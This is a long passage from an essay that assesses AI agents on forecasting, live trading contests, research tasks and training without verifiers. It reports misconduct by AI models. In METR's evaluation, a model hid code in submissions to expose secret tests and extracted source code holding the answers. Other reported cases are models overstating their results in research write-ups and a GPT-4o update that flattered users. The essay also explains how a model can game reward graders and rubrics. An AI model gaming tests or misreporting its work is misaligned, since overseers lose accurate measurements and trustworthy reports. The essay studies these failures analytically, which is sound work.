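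Tournament questions are also precise, because someone has already made them so. Even then, Metaculus had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions in its spring bot contest. A manufacturer might want to know whether a supplier is reliable, but no tournament could score that question. Someone has to turn it into a precise one, such as whether the supplier will deliver within five days of the agreed date in at least eleven of the next twelve months. The precise question may miss what matters, for example if the parts arrive on time but don't fit.

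Someone also has to notice which questions are worth asking. The manufacturer may forecast delivery dates well while the real danger is that a competitor is about to buy the supplier. Tournaments supply the questions, so a bot's score doesn't measure whether it would have thought to ask about the purchase. Good Judgment makes a related complaint about ForecastBench. The benchmark's market questions include whether July would be the warmest on record, while Good Judgment's clients tend to ask about unfamiliar political situations with little data to go on.

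Decisions usually depend on what would happen under each option. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Questions about causes are harder still. If a party tends to win elections when the economy is already weak, a poor economy after its victory doesn't show that its policies did harm. History can't be rerun with the other party in power, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

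Forecasters have also predicted AI progress poorly. Alexander writes that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that past trends are a poor guide when the subject is changing this fast, though a single surprise at 5% would mean little.

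The tournaments also leave out opponents, even when the questions are about wars. The generals in the news don't know what a bot has predicted and couldn't gain anything by proving it wrong. But if an army expects an attack from the north and moves its troops there, the enemy can see the movement and attack from the south, so a forecast that was correct when the army made it may be wrong by the time of the attack. A milder case in business is a manufacturer that expects late deliveries and orders from a second firm. The first supplier, seeing its orders fall, may give the manufacturer's work even lower priority or start delivering on time to win the business back.

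## Financial markets, where patterns vanish once they are used

A general or a supplier may change plans in response to a forecast. In a financial market, a response is almost certain, because anyone who can predict a price has a reason to trade on the prediction, and the trade moves the price. Because profit is easy to measure, trading isolates the problem of adaptive opponents better than most of the earlier cases do.

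### Why a good prediction may earn nothing

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, imagines a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or about 91%, for heads on the next toss. Yudkowsky writes that someone who reasons this way will be a fine scientist but will lose money in finance, because everybody else has seen the nine heads too.

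The example is a deliberate exaggeration, since people's beliefs affect the price of a bet on a real coin, not the coin itself. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads. At 50 cents it is a bargain, so people buy it until it costs about 91 cents. Heads is still the likely result, but buying the ticket no longer earns anything on average. One of Yudkowsky's readers commented that future events can be predictable even when future prices are not.

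In an anti-inductive domain, a pattern weakens once people find it and act on it. Yudkowsky's example is the Dow Jones share index, which once tended to drop on Fridays and rise on Mondays. The pattern disappeared after people noticed and published it.

Traders can erase a price pattern by trading on it. Suppose a share usually costs $100 on Friday and $102 on Monday, and traders start buying it on Friday to sell on Monday. Each trader raises the Friday price by 10 cents and lowers the Monday price by 10 cents. Trading costs are 20 cents a share.

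| Traders using the pattern | Friday price | Monday price | Profit per share after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.10 | $101.90 | $1.60 |
| 5 | $100.50 | $101.50 | $0.80 |
| 7 | $100.70 | $101.30 | $0.40 |
| 9 | $100.90 | $101.10 | $0.00 |
| 10 | $101.00 | $101.00 | −$0.20 |

The tenth trader may have studied years of prices from before the others arrived. Those prices would lead her to expect a $2 gain, but she would lose 20 cents on every share.

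This is the reasoning behind the efficient-market hypothesis. The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1965 (quoted by Goldberg and Frydman) that competition among many intelligent participants makes a security's price a good estimate of its real value. But Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that if prices already reflected everything, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any. In their model, prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, which leaves those traders some reward. In the table, if finding and monitoring the pattern costs a trader 40 cents a share, an eighth trader would not join the first seven, and a gap of 60 cents would remain.

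The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy in 1976. A relationship in past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, can break down when a government tries to exploit it, because people change their behaviour in response.

### How much published patterns lose

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 characteristics that researchers had found to predict stock returns. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower outside the period originally studied and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 10% a year in the original data would have earned about 7.4% in new data and 4.2% after publication.

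The 26% fall partly reflects luck, since researchers who search through many patterns will find some that worked only by chance. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the patterns from the published research. The patterns that had looked most profitable lost the most. More of the return survived in stocks that are risky or difficult to trade, which fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument. On average, though, published patterns kept about 42% of their original return, so "vanish" is usually too strong a word.

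### What this means for a trained model

A trading model learns from past market data, which contains patterns that were profitable because too few people were using them. Other traders have the same data. By the time the model starts trading, they have probably acted on the patterns that were easiest to learn, so the model has learned to exploit trading behavior that has since changed.

This argument holds for a model that only repeats old patterns, but an agent could do better in at least two ways. It could learn how other traders adapt, which may be a pattern that lasts. For instance, it could expect any newly published pattern to lose about half its value. It could also follow current prices and news, and search for facts that other traders haven't looked up.

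News is hard to profit from because other traders read it too. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule on American shares in 2026. The rule was to buy a share for a day after good company news and bet against it after bad news. It appeared to earn 0.32% per trade in a simulation that matched news to prices by date, but that simulation allowed trades at the 4 p.m. price on headlines that came out in the evening. When the rule had to wait for the next morning's opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade because prices had already moved overnight.

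Wang then had six small and mid-size language models trade shares in 56 large American companies once a week, using prices and headlines from 2020, 2022 and 2026. In 2026, up to November 11, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while an S&P 500 index fund returned 12.1%. When the market fell in 2022, all six models lost less than the index. The amount of cash the models held largely explains both results.

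Wang tested for skill by calculating each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what came from the overall market and from common investing styles, such as buying recent winners. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The models' choices did about as well as shares picked at random from the same industry on the same day. The models tended to buy companies with good news, but in a further experiment two of them earned about as much without any headlines.

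Testing a model on past prices can also mislead because the model may remember them. One of Wang's models guessed how shares had moved in 2022 without any market data, and its guesses correlated at 0.69 with the actual movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Some simulations report much better results. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a Tsinghua University study that hid the identities of Chinese companies to keep models from remembering them. From the start of 2024 to April 2026, Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the Chinese share index, while a Kimi model lost 24.2%. Qwen's gain could still have come from taking more risk in a rising market. Wang cites a benchmark on Chinese shares, also with hidden identities, in which market and style exposure accounted for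 most of the agents' returns.

### Live trading since 2025

Testing models in a live market avoids the problem of memory because nobody knows what will happen next. The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. Its first season gave six models the same instructions and let them trade cryptocurrencies without access to news. They could borrow up to 20 times their stake, and at that limit a 5% move against them would wipe it out. The next season, 1.5, used tokens that track American technology shares. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives results for both seasons, and ThinkAdvisor (2026) covers the second.

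Three other groups ran tests in 2026. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models bet on Kalshi and Polymarket, exchanges where people trade on the outcomes of public events. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that traded memecoins, which are highly volatile joke currencies, with their users' money. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes ten agents trading foreign currencies at live prices and reports the range of their returns.

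| Test | Dates | Starting sum per agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | October 18 to early November 2025 | $10,000 | Two of six models made money, gaining 22% and 5% |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | Two weeks from November 20, 2025 | $10,000 in each of four contests | 6 of 32 accounts made money, and the total fell by about a third |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | January 12 to March 9, 2026 | $10,000 | All six models lost money, from 16.0% to 30.8% |
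| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | February 9 to March 9, 2026 | $10,000 | Five models lost up to 2.7%, and one made no trades |
| Memecoin agents | February 26 to March 18, 2026 | Chosen by the user | The median account lost 51%, and 16% made money |
| HKU currency test | From April 2026 | $100,000 | From a gain of 9.9% to a loss of 15.1% |

Sources differ on the size of the losses in Alpha Arena's first season. Sina reports losses of 31% to 63%, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also puts GPT-5's loss at 63%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* includes balances posted by Nof1's founder that imply losses of 42% to 59%. There was also no comparison with holding bitcoin over the same days.

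The contest season was too short to identify a good trader. In late October, two models had more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025), an analysis of the contest, simulated traders who bought and sold at random with similar borrowing, and about 10% of them did as well as the best model had by then. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do that well is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. By the end of the season, none of the models stood out from the random traders.

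The rankings also changed from one test to the next. A Qwen model won the first season with only 43 trades, but in one contest of season 1.5, Qwen made 1,418 trades and lost to a newer Grok model. DeepSeek came second in cryptocurrencies and last in HKU's currency test. The markets and model versions differed, but lasting skill should have produced a steadier order. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 presents the first season mainly as a way to discover the models' trading habits, and promises more statistical rigour in later seasons. According to Sina, the research firm Flat Circle tracks 11 similar contests, and the median model made money in only two of them.

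### Were the losses due to adapting opponents?

These losses are too large for the anti-inductive argument to explain, so the results support the proposed limit less strongly than they first appear to. If prices already reflect what everybody knows, a trader without skill should lose only the cost of trading on average. Losing a third of the money in two weeks requires something more, such as heavy borrowing or constant buying and selling.

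The memecoin accounts paid a fee of 2.3% on every exchange. Thirty exchanges of the whole account would leave about half the money (0.977^30), even if prices never moved. The median account ended with 49%. The agents often traded only part of an account at a time, so fees could explain much of the loss but perhaps not all of it. Larger accounts seem to have done better, since users as a group withdrew 92% of the currency they deposited.

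Barton and colleagues studied a second group of agents from June to August 2026. These agents mostly traded with pretend money at live prices, and as a group they would have lost money even without fees. They borrowed about five times their stake however volatile the market was. About 43% of their positions were up by at least 3% at some point in the first day, but nearly half of those ended in a loss. A mechanical rule for closing positions would have improved results by 0.39% per position. These failures are poor risk management, which ordinary software can partly correct.

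Barton and colleagues also compared these agents with people trading on the same exchange, and the agents did clearly worse. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades and the people on 50%. Over the week, 15% of active agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the people. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders, but this is one of the few direct comparisons with people in a live market.

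A stronger model might not have helped much. Barton and colleagues gave several leading models the same 416 recorded situations and found no significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions over short periods.

The memecoin test also produced a crowded trade. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model, and 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour on March 1. If thousands of copies of a model buy the same asset at once, they push up the price each of them pays, so a successful trading model could lose its advantage as more people use it.

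Prediction Arena's results are harder to dismiss because its agents couldn't borrow. By spring 2026, the best forecasting bots were nearly as good as professionals, but an accurate forecast is not enough to make money. An agent that correctly puts the chance of a ceasefire at 70% has no profitable bet if the price is already 70 cents. It also has to pay the gap between the buying and selling prices, which Zhang and colleagues say is often 2 to 5 cents. The Prediction Arena agents used ordinary models with a few basic tools, so they were probably weaker than the best forecasting bots.

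The agents could also learn from live results. Before every decision, each one received a summary of its recent losing and winning patterns, with advice on what to avoid or repeat. All six had lost money by mid-February and had lost more by March 9. The written feedback was evidently not enough to stop the losses, at least over eight weeks.

Training on market feedback might work better. Sina reports that Nof1 plans to test its own models in a second season, which had not begun by late November, and that it sees real markets as a long-term training ground for agents. But failed attempts lose real money, and a live market, like a supply negotiation, can't be restarted. Replaying old prices is cheap, but the other traders in the recorded data don't respond to the model's trades.

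### The claimed profits of forecasting firms

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports much better results from two founders he met at a prediction-market conference in June 2026, and he believes both of them. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander later identifies the company as Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. The other, apparently from the forecasting company FutureSearch, said his firm was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

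Luck alone probably doesn't explain the first claim. If every bet is fair, a gambler who starts with $35 and can't borrow will end with $35 on average, whatever system they use. The chance of reaching $2 million is then at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. One such success would be unsurprising if tens of thousands of people had tried, but Preseen's tournament results are separate evidence of skill. If the figure is accurate, the system probably had an advantage.

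The advantage may not last. Thirty-five dollars can double repeatedly in small markets that few people study, but a bet of $2 million would push the price against the bettor. At the same rate of growth, another seven months would turn $2 million into more than $100 billion. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument allows for this kind of profit, because a bot that reads obscure documents cheaply will find facts that weren't worth a human trader's time. Once several firms run such bots, competition should drive the profits down.

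The 25% claim is harder to judge. The portfolio was market-neutral, meaning that it bet on some shares rising and others falling so that a general rise in the market wouldn't help it. How long a record must be to rule out luck depends on how much its returns vary. A common standard requires the advantage to be twice the standard error, the typical size of an error due to chance. If s is the standard error after one year, then:

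years needed = (2 × s / yearly advantage)²

In Wang's simulations, s was typically about 7.2%. With that much variation, a 25% annual advantage would show up in about four months, but a 5% annual advantage would take more than eight years. If s were 20%, even the 25% advantage would take about two and a half years.

These calculations assume that somebody chose the trader before seeing the results. In practice, people hear about the successful traders, a problem known as survivorship bias. In a test where the typical memecoin account lost half its money, about 570 account owners could truthfully say that their AI had made money. If a hundred firms with no skill trade for a year, two or three will probably look significantly better than the market.

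Both figures Alexander heard came from the founders themselves. A useful audit would have to cover every account and strategy a firm had tried, with the dates of all deposits, because an accurate statement for one account doesn't show whether others failed. Outsiders can check the trades in Alpha Arena's first season because the exchange records them on a public ledger.

Published results can also leave out successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on agents, notes that people in finance tend to keep strong results private, although some published studies make their agents look better by testing them over short periods when prices were rising. A firm with an excellent trading agent would have good reason to keep it secret, because publishing the method would help competitors use up the profit. Public contests may therefore understate how well the best trading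 systems perform, and nobody outside those firms can tell by how much.

### Spam and fraud filters

Email spammers and card fraudsters also change their methods when a filter catches them, but trained filters have remained useful for decades because their operators keep retraining them. Users mark unwanted messages within hours, and cardholders dispute charges they didn't make, so new examples keep arriving with fairly reliable labels. Each update leaves room for new tricks, as KataGo's patches did, but the operator can issue another update the next day.

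Spam filtering also has a different goal from trading. A spam filter is still useful when every email provider has one, whereas a trading method loses its value once every competitor adopts it. The filter only has to make spam expensive enough that less of it is worth sending, even if some messages get through and other filters work better. A manufacturer's agent that checks invoices for fraud has this easier kind of task. To profit by predicting the price of steel, the same agent would need information that other traders have not already included in the price.

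## Research tasks that no program can grade

Research tests the half of the proposed limit that concerns tasks without a verifier, since usually nobody is working against the researcher. A researcher who spends a year on the wrong question may never find out that a better one was available, whereas a trader who makes a bad bet can see the loss in her account. Agents do clearly worse at research than at checkable work. They have kept improving at it, though how fast is much less certain.

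### What messiness costs

In METR's first study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also tried to measure how much worse agents perform when a task is less tidy than a test. They scored all but their shortest tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy, including unclear criteria for success, limited resources, an environment that changes during the task, and a need to coordinate with others in real time.

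The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Among tasks of similar length, the success rate fell by about 8 percentage points with each additional point, so an agent would succeed about 24 percentage points less often at a task scoring 6 than at one scoring 3. Transcripts of failed attempts fit this pattern, with agents struggling when they got no clear feedback or had to find information on their own.

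But success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Within the range they tested, this counts against both the strong version of the limit, which predicts a plateau, and the weak version, which predicts slower progress.

That range leaves out most research. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Every task in the study was also graded automatically, however messy it was in other ways. The 8-point effect can't stay constant at higher scores, because an agent that succeeds half the time at a score of 3 would reach a success rate of zero at a little over 9 and a negative rate after that. The effect must shrink at some point, but the study can't show where.

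### Work that passes the test but isn't good enough

Even for software, a program's grade can differ from the judgment of a person who has to use the result. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code changes written by recent agents that passed all the automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

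An agent can also exploit the test. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

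| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Checkable tasks are therefore harder to check accurately than the limit implies, and part of the apparent gap in agents' performance between checkable and uncheckable work comes from tests that score agents too highly.

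### METR's judgement tasks

METR has since added harder tasks, including some that only people can grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 20, 2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

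Two of the new tasks required judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful and that the models scored arguments worse than people did.

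The same summary quotes METR as placing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with none of the designs being useful, unless a design could clear the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to adopt. The press accounts don't explain the bar or mention any human designs that staff graded the same way. Many human proposals would presumably be useless too.

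The press accounts changed other details too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the horizon as about a full working week, but 27 hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days, and a model fails half the time on tasks of that length. Both press accounts give the doubling time on METR's original chart as about four months, whereas Kwa and colleagues found seven. The headlines also emphasise a failure of judgement, while Kinniment and colleagues' title emphasises rapid improvement and the growing difficulty of measuring it.

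METR's results don't establish Faisal's further conclusion that AI is improving far more slowly where nobody can define a good result. He notes that there are few judgement tasks and that METR mostly estimated how long people would need for the new tasks. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is an improvement, but nobody can convert it into a doubling time to compare with 3.6 months.

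### Scoring arguments when nobody knows the answer

The philosophical task shows how researchers can measure skill without a verifier. METR probably used the collection from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), since METR (2026) lists it among its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody knows whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but people on both sides can often agree on whether an objection to it is any good. Cooper and colleagues therefore collected 951 objections to short written arguments and had experts rate each one on how central its target was, how strongly it hit that target, correctness, clarity and overall quality.

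One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The second premise contains an "ought", because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones. Three experts gave full marks for strength to an objection making this point. They gave between 0 and 0.1 out of 1 to a tempting but mistaken objection that places the "ought" in the first premise, which only reports what she believes. Claude Opus 4 gave that mistaken objection 0.9.

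Cooper and colleagues score a model on how it orders pairs of objections to the same argument. The error for a pair is zero if the model's order matches the experts', and otherwise it is the difference between the experts' ratings. Suppose the experts rate three objections 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model swaps the last two. Its error is 0.3 on one of the three pairs and zero on the other two, so its average error is 0.1.

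More capable models generally did better, which suggests that some general skill carries over to philosophy. But the reasoning mode that helps so much with mathematics usually didn't improve the scores. The models were from 2025, and examples of careful ratings in the prompt could lead to more thorough reasoning and fewer mistakes.

The standard here is the opinion of a few people. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 objections, and Caspar Oesterheld, the next most active rater, rated 211. For one objection to an argument about voting systems, four experts gave overall ratings between 0.27 and 0.35, but their ratings of its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. A model that disagrees with the experts is usually wrong, but it would get the same score if it were right.

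### Giving agents real research

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a more demanding test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

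Verification explains only part of this failure. A program can measure the gain from a training method, which is how Epoch AI arrived at 15% and 2%. The agents could also run experiments to test finished methods, but each experiment took time and money, and after a disappointing result they had no verifier to identify a more promising direction.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that other researchers had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and the researchers may have been harder to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. But they were also best placed to notice when a plausible analysis missed the point.

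Tests on real office work give similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its general index of AI ability.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The proposed limit doesn't predict this difference well, because code for serving models is easier to test than most of a researcher's work. Something other than the lack of a verifier must make it hard, perhaps the size of the existing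 system or knowledge that colleagues haven't written down.

Succeeding about half the time at tasks of two to four hours is far below METR's 27 hours. The pace of improvement may be closer. Kwa and colleagues model an agent's chance of success as

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. They found that agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks about a fifth as long as those they complete half the time, which makes β about 0.86. If the same value holds at OpenAI, going from 23% to 46% means that the horizon on these tasks grew about 3.4 times in seven months and doubled roughly every four months. That is nearly as fast as METR's trend on checkable tasks, though from a much lower level, just as the messiness study found.

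This estimate is rough because researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, which would make the agents look better, or begun to hand over harder ones, which would make them look worse. The writer and investor Ramez Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind and reached a different conclusion. According to Faisal, he found that agents completed real tasks 80% of the time only if the tasks took no more than about 9 minutes at Google or 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, and the gap had roughly tripled since June. If Naam is right, progress on real work is falling behind, as the weak version predicts.

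### How research can speed up anyway

Two weeks before its November update, METR published an assessment that seems to conflict with all this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

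Outsiders can check only part of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the conclusion is right, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

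1. Capabilities grow through better methods and through more computing power for training. If the two contribute equally and only methods speed up, progress in methods must triple for the total to double. If methods contribute two thirds, it must go up 2.5 times. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress needs four to nine times the labour.
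3. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. Staying at the higher pace therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. Estimates from other data are lower. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that this implied coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' speed.

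Agents can speed up research this much even though the research they do alone gets rejected. In the studies by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, agents had to do the whole job, whereas at Anthropic people can choose the question, read the results and throw out bad ones. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering but reached conclusions the judges rejected, so a researcher who supplied the missing judgement could have left most of the work to them.

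When experiments are cheap, an agent can also make up for some lack of judgement by testing more ideas. If only 2% of its ideas work and it tests 100 of them reliably, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. A person with better judgement might need only five attempts, but that matters less when the other 95 cost little. This approach becomes too expensive for methods that show their value only in a very large training run.

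The main public evidence for the speed-up METR measured is an internal version of Epoch AI's general index, which combines benchmark scores. Epoch AI's caution about tasks that are harder to verify therefore applies. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast at what benchmarks measure, with a smaller speed-up in judgement.

These explanations work only up to a point. If a researcher used to spend 20% of her time on judgement that AI can't help with, she could work at most five times as fast, even if agents did everything else instantly. For a tenfold speed-up, such work must have taken at most 10% of her time. So if Cotra's estimate is right, agents must already be taking over some of the judgement, or judgement must have been a smaller part of the job than researchers think. Either would weaken the proposed limit, at least for AI research. But the tenfold figure comes from a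 simple model and informal reports, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Training without a verifier

Developers can train a model on almost any task if they can score each attempt. When no program can produce the score, they have four main substitutes, and a model can learn to exploit each of them.

In training on **human preference**, people compare two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. But people prefer some things for bad reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the other signals that had kept flattery in check.

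**A model as grader.** Asking people to rate millions of answers is too slow, so a reward model usually stands in for them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how this goes wrong in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large model play the part of the human judge and trained smaller graders to imitate it. When they generated many answers and picked the one a small grader liked best, the judge's own score followed roughly

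R = d · (α − β · d)

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the grader. The judge's score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, even though the small grader's score keeps going up. Better graders put off the peak but didn't remove it.

Experts can write a rubric that lists what a good answer contains, and a grading model checks each item. This makes grading easier and more consistent. But suppose a manufacturer trains an agent to recommend suppliers and gives points for comparing three firms, citing delivery records and naming the main risk. The agent can get full marks by comparing one serious candidate with two hopeless ones and naming a risk everybody knows.

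The ratings by Cooper and colleagues could serve as training material of this kind, but the researchers note that a model could score well by recognising who wrote an objection, without understanding it. The long objections they wrote in their own style are almost always strong, while those written by models are disproportionately weak.

**Delayed outcomes.** When a task's outcome takes a long time to arrive, past results can be used instead, as they are for forecasting bots. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers and trained GPT-4.1 to predict which idea had performed better in experiments. With a tool for searching papers, the trained model picked the right idea in 77% of pairs from papers published after its training data ended. Models without this training did no better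 than guessing. On ideas about language processing, the trained model was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a group of human experts.

This is strong evidence that a training signal for research taste exists. But published papers leave out most of the ideas that failed, and picking the better of two given ideas is easier than thinking of a new one. When people can influence the outcome, as with citations, a model could also learn to favour fashionable topics over important ones.

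How well such training transfers is still largely unknown. *Where and What to Reward?* suggests that skill may transfer better from uncheckable tasks to checkable ones than the other way round. METR's evaluation-design task is closer to research, but outsiders can't tell what caused the improvement there. General skill may have carried over, or Anthropic may have trained its models on similar work.

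### When the goal itself is unclear

All four substitutes require somebody to know what the agent is supposed to achieve, but the instructions often don't specify this. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. An agent that chooses a poor measure of success can carry out every later step well and still produce something useless.

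The obvious remedy is to ask. An agent should ask when

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose the manufacturer tells its agent to find a better supplier, and the agent is 70% sure that "better" means cheaper. Searching for the wrong kind of supplier would waste $500, and asking would take $50 worth of a manager's time. Guessing would cost $150 on average, so the agent should ask. If it were 95% sure, guessing would cost only $25 on average, so it should start the search without asking.

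To apply this rule, the agent has to notice that the instruction is unclear. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) by removing important details from programming tasks and letting agents question a simulated user. The agents' main weakness was telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, though better prompts or training might help. When they did ask questions, they got useful information and solved considerably more tasks.

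Training against a verifier may make agents worse at deciding when to ask a question. In coding exercises like those of Ye and colleagues, asking earns no reward, while a guess sometimes passes. A developer could add a simulated user who answers questions and subtract a little reward for each question, which would make the decision to ask another task that a program can check.

That works when the user knows the answer. The manager can say whether she wants lower prices or faster delivery. But if she asks the agent to find out why the firm is losing customers, she may not know whether to look at prices, quality or a competitor's new product. She also can't say in advance what a good answer would look like. The agent has to propose a way to frame the problem, and she has to judge whether it makes sense.

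## How well humans do in the same conditions

An AI agent's failure at research or trading is weaker evidence of a limit on AI if people fail at the same thing. A manufacturer choosing between an agent and a human buyer needs only the better negotiator of the two, not a perfect one. If people also learn little from late and unclear feedback and lose to opponents who study them, the proposed limit reflects how hard the tasks are and isn't specific to AI.

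This objection matters most in contests, because winning depends on the gap between the two sides. The Elo scale, which Foaster uses to rate models at Werewolf, makes this explicit:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's lead in rating points. A player rated 1200 beats one rated 1000 about 76% of the time, and a player rated 2800 beats one rated 2600 just as often. An agent that bargains badly can therefore get the better deal if the people it deals with bargain slightly worse. The formula does not account for loops like the one that let a weak adversary beat KataGo, so it describes average performance and not exploitability.

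### When experience produces skill

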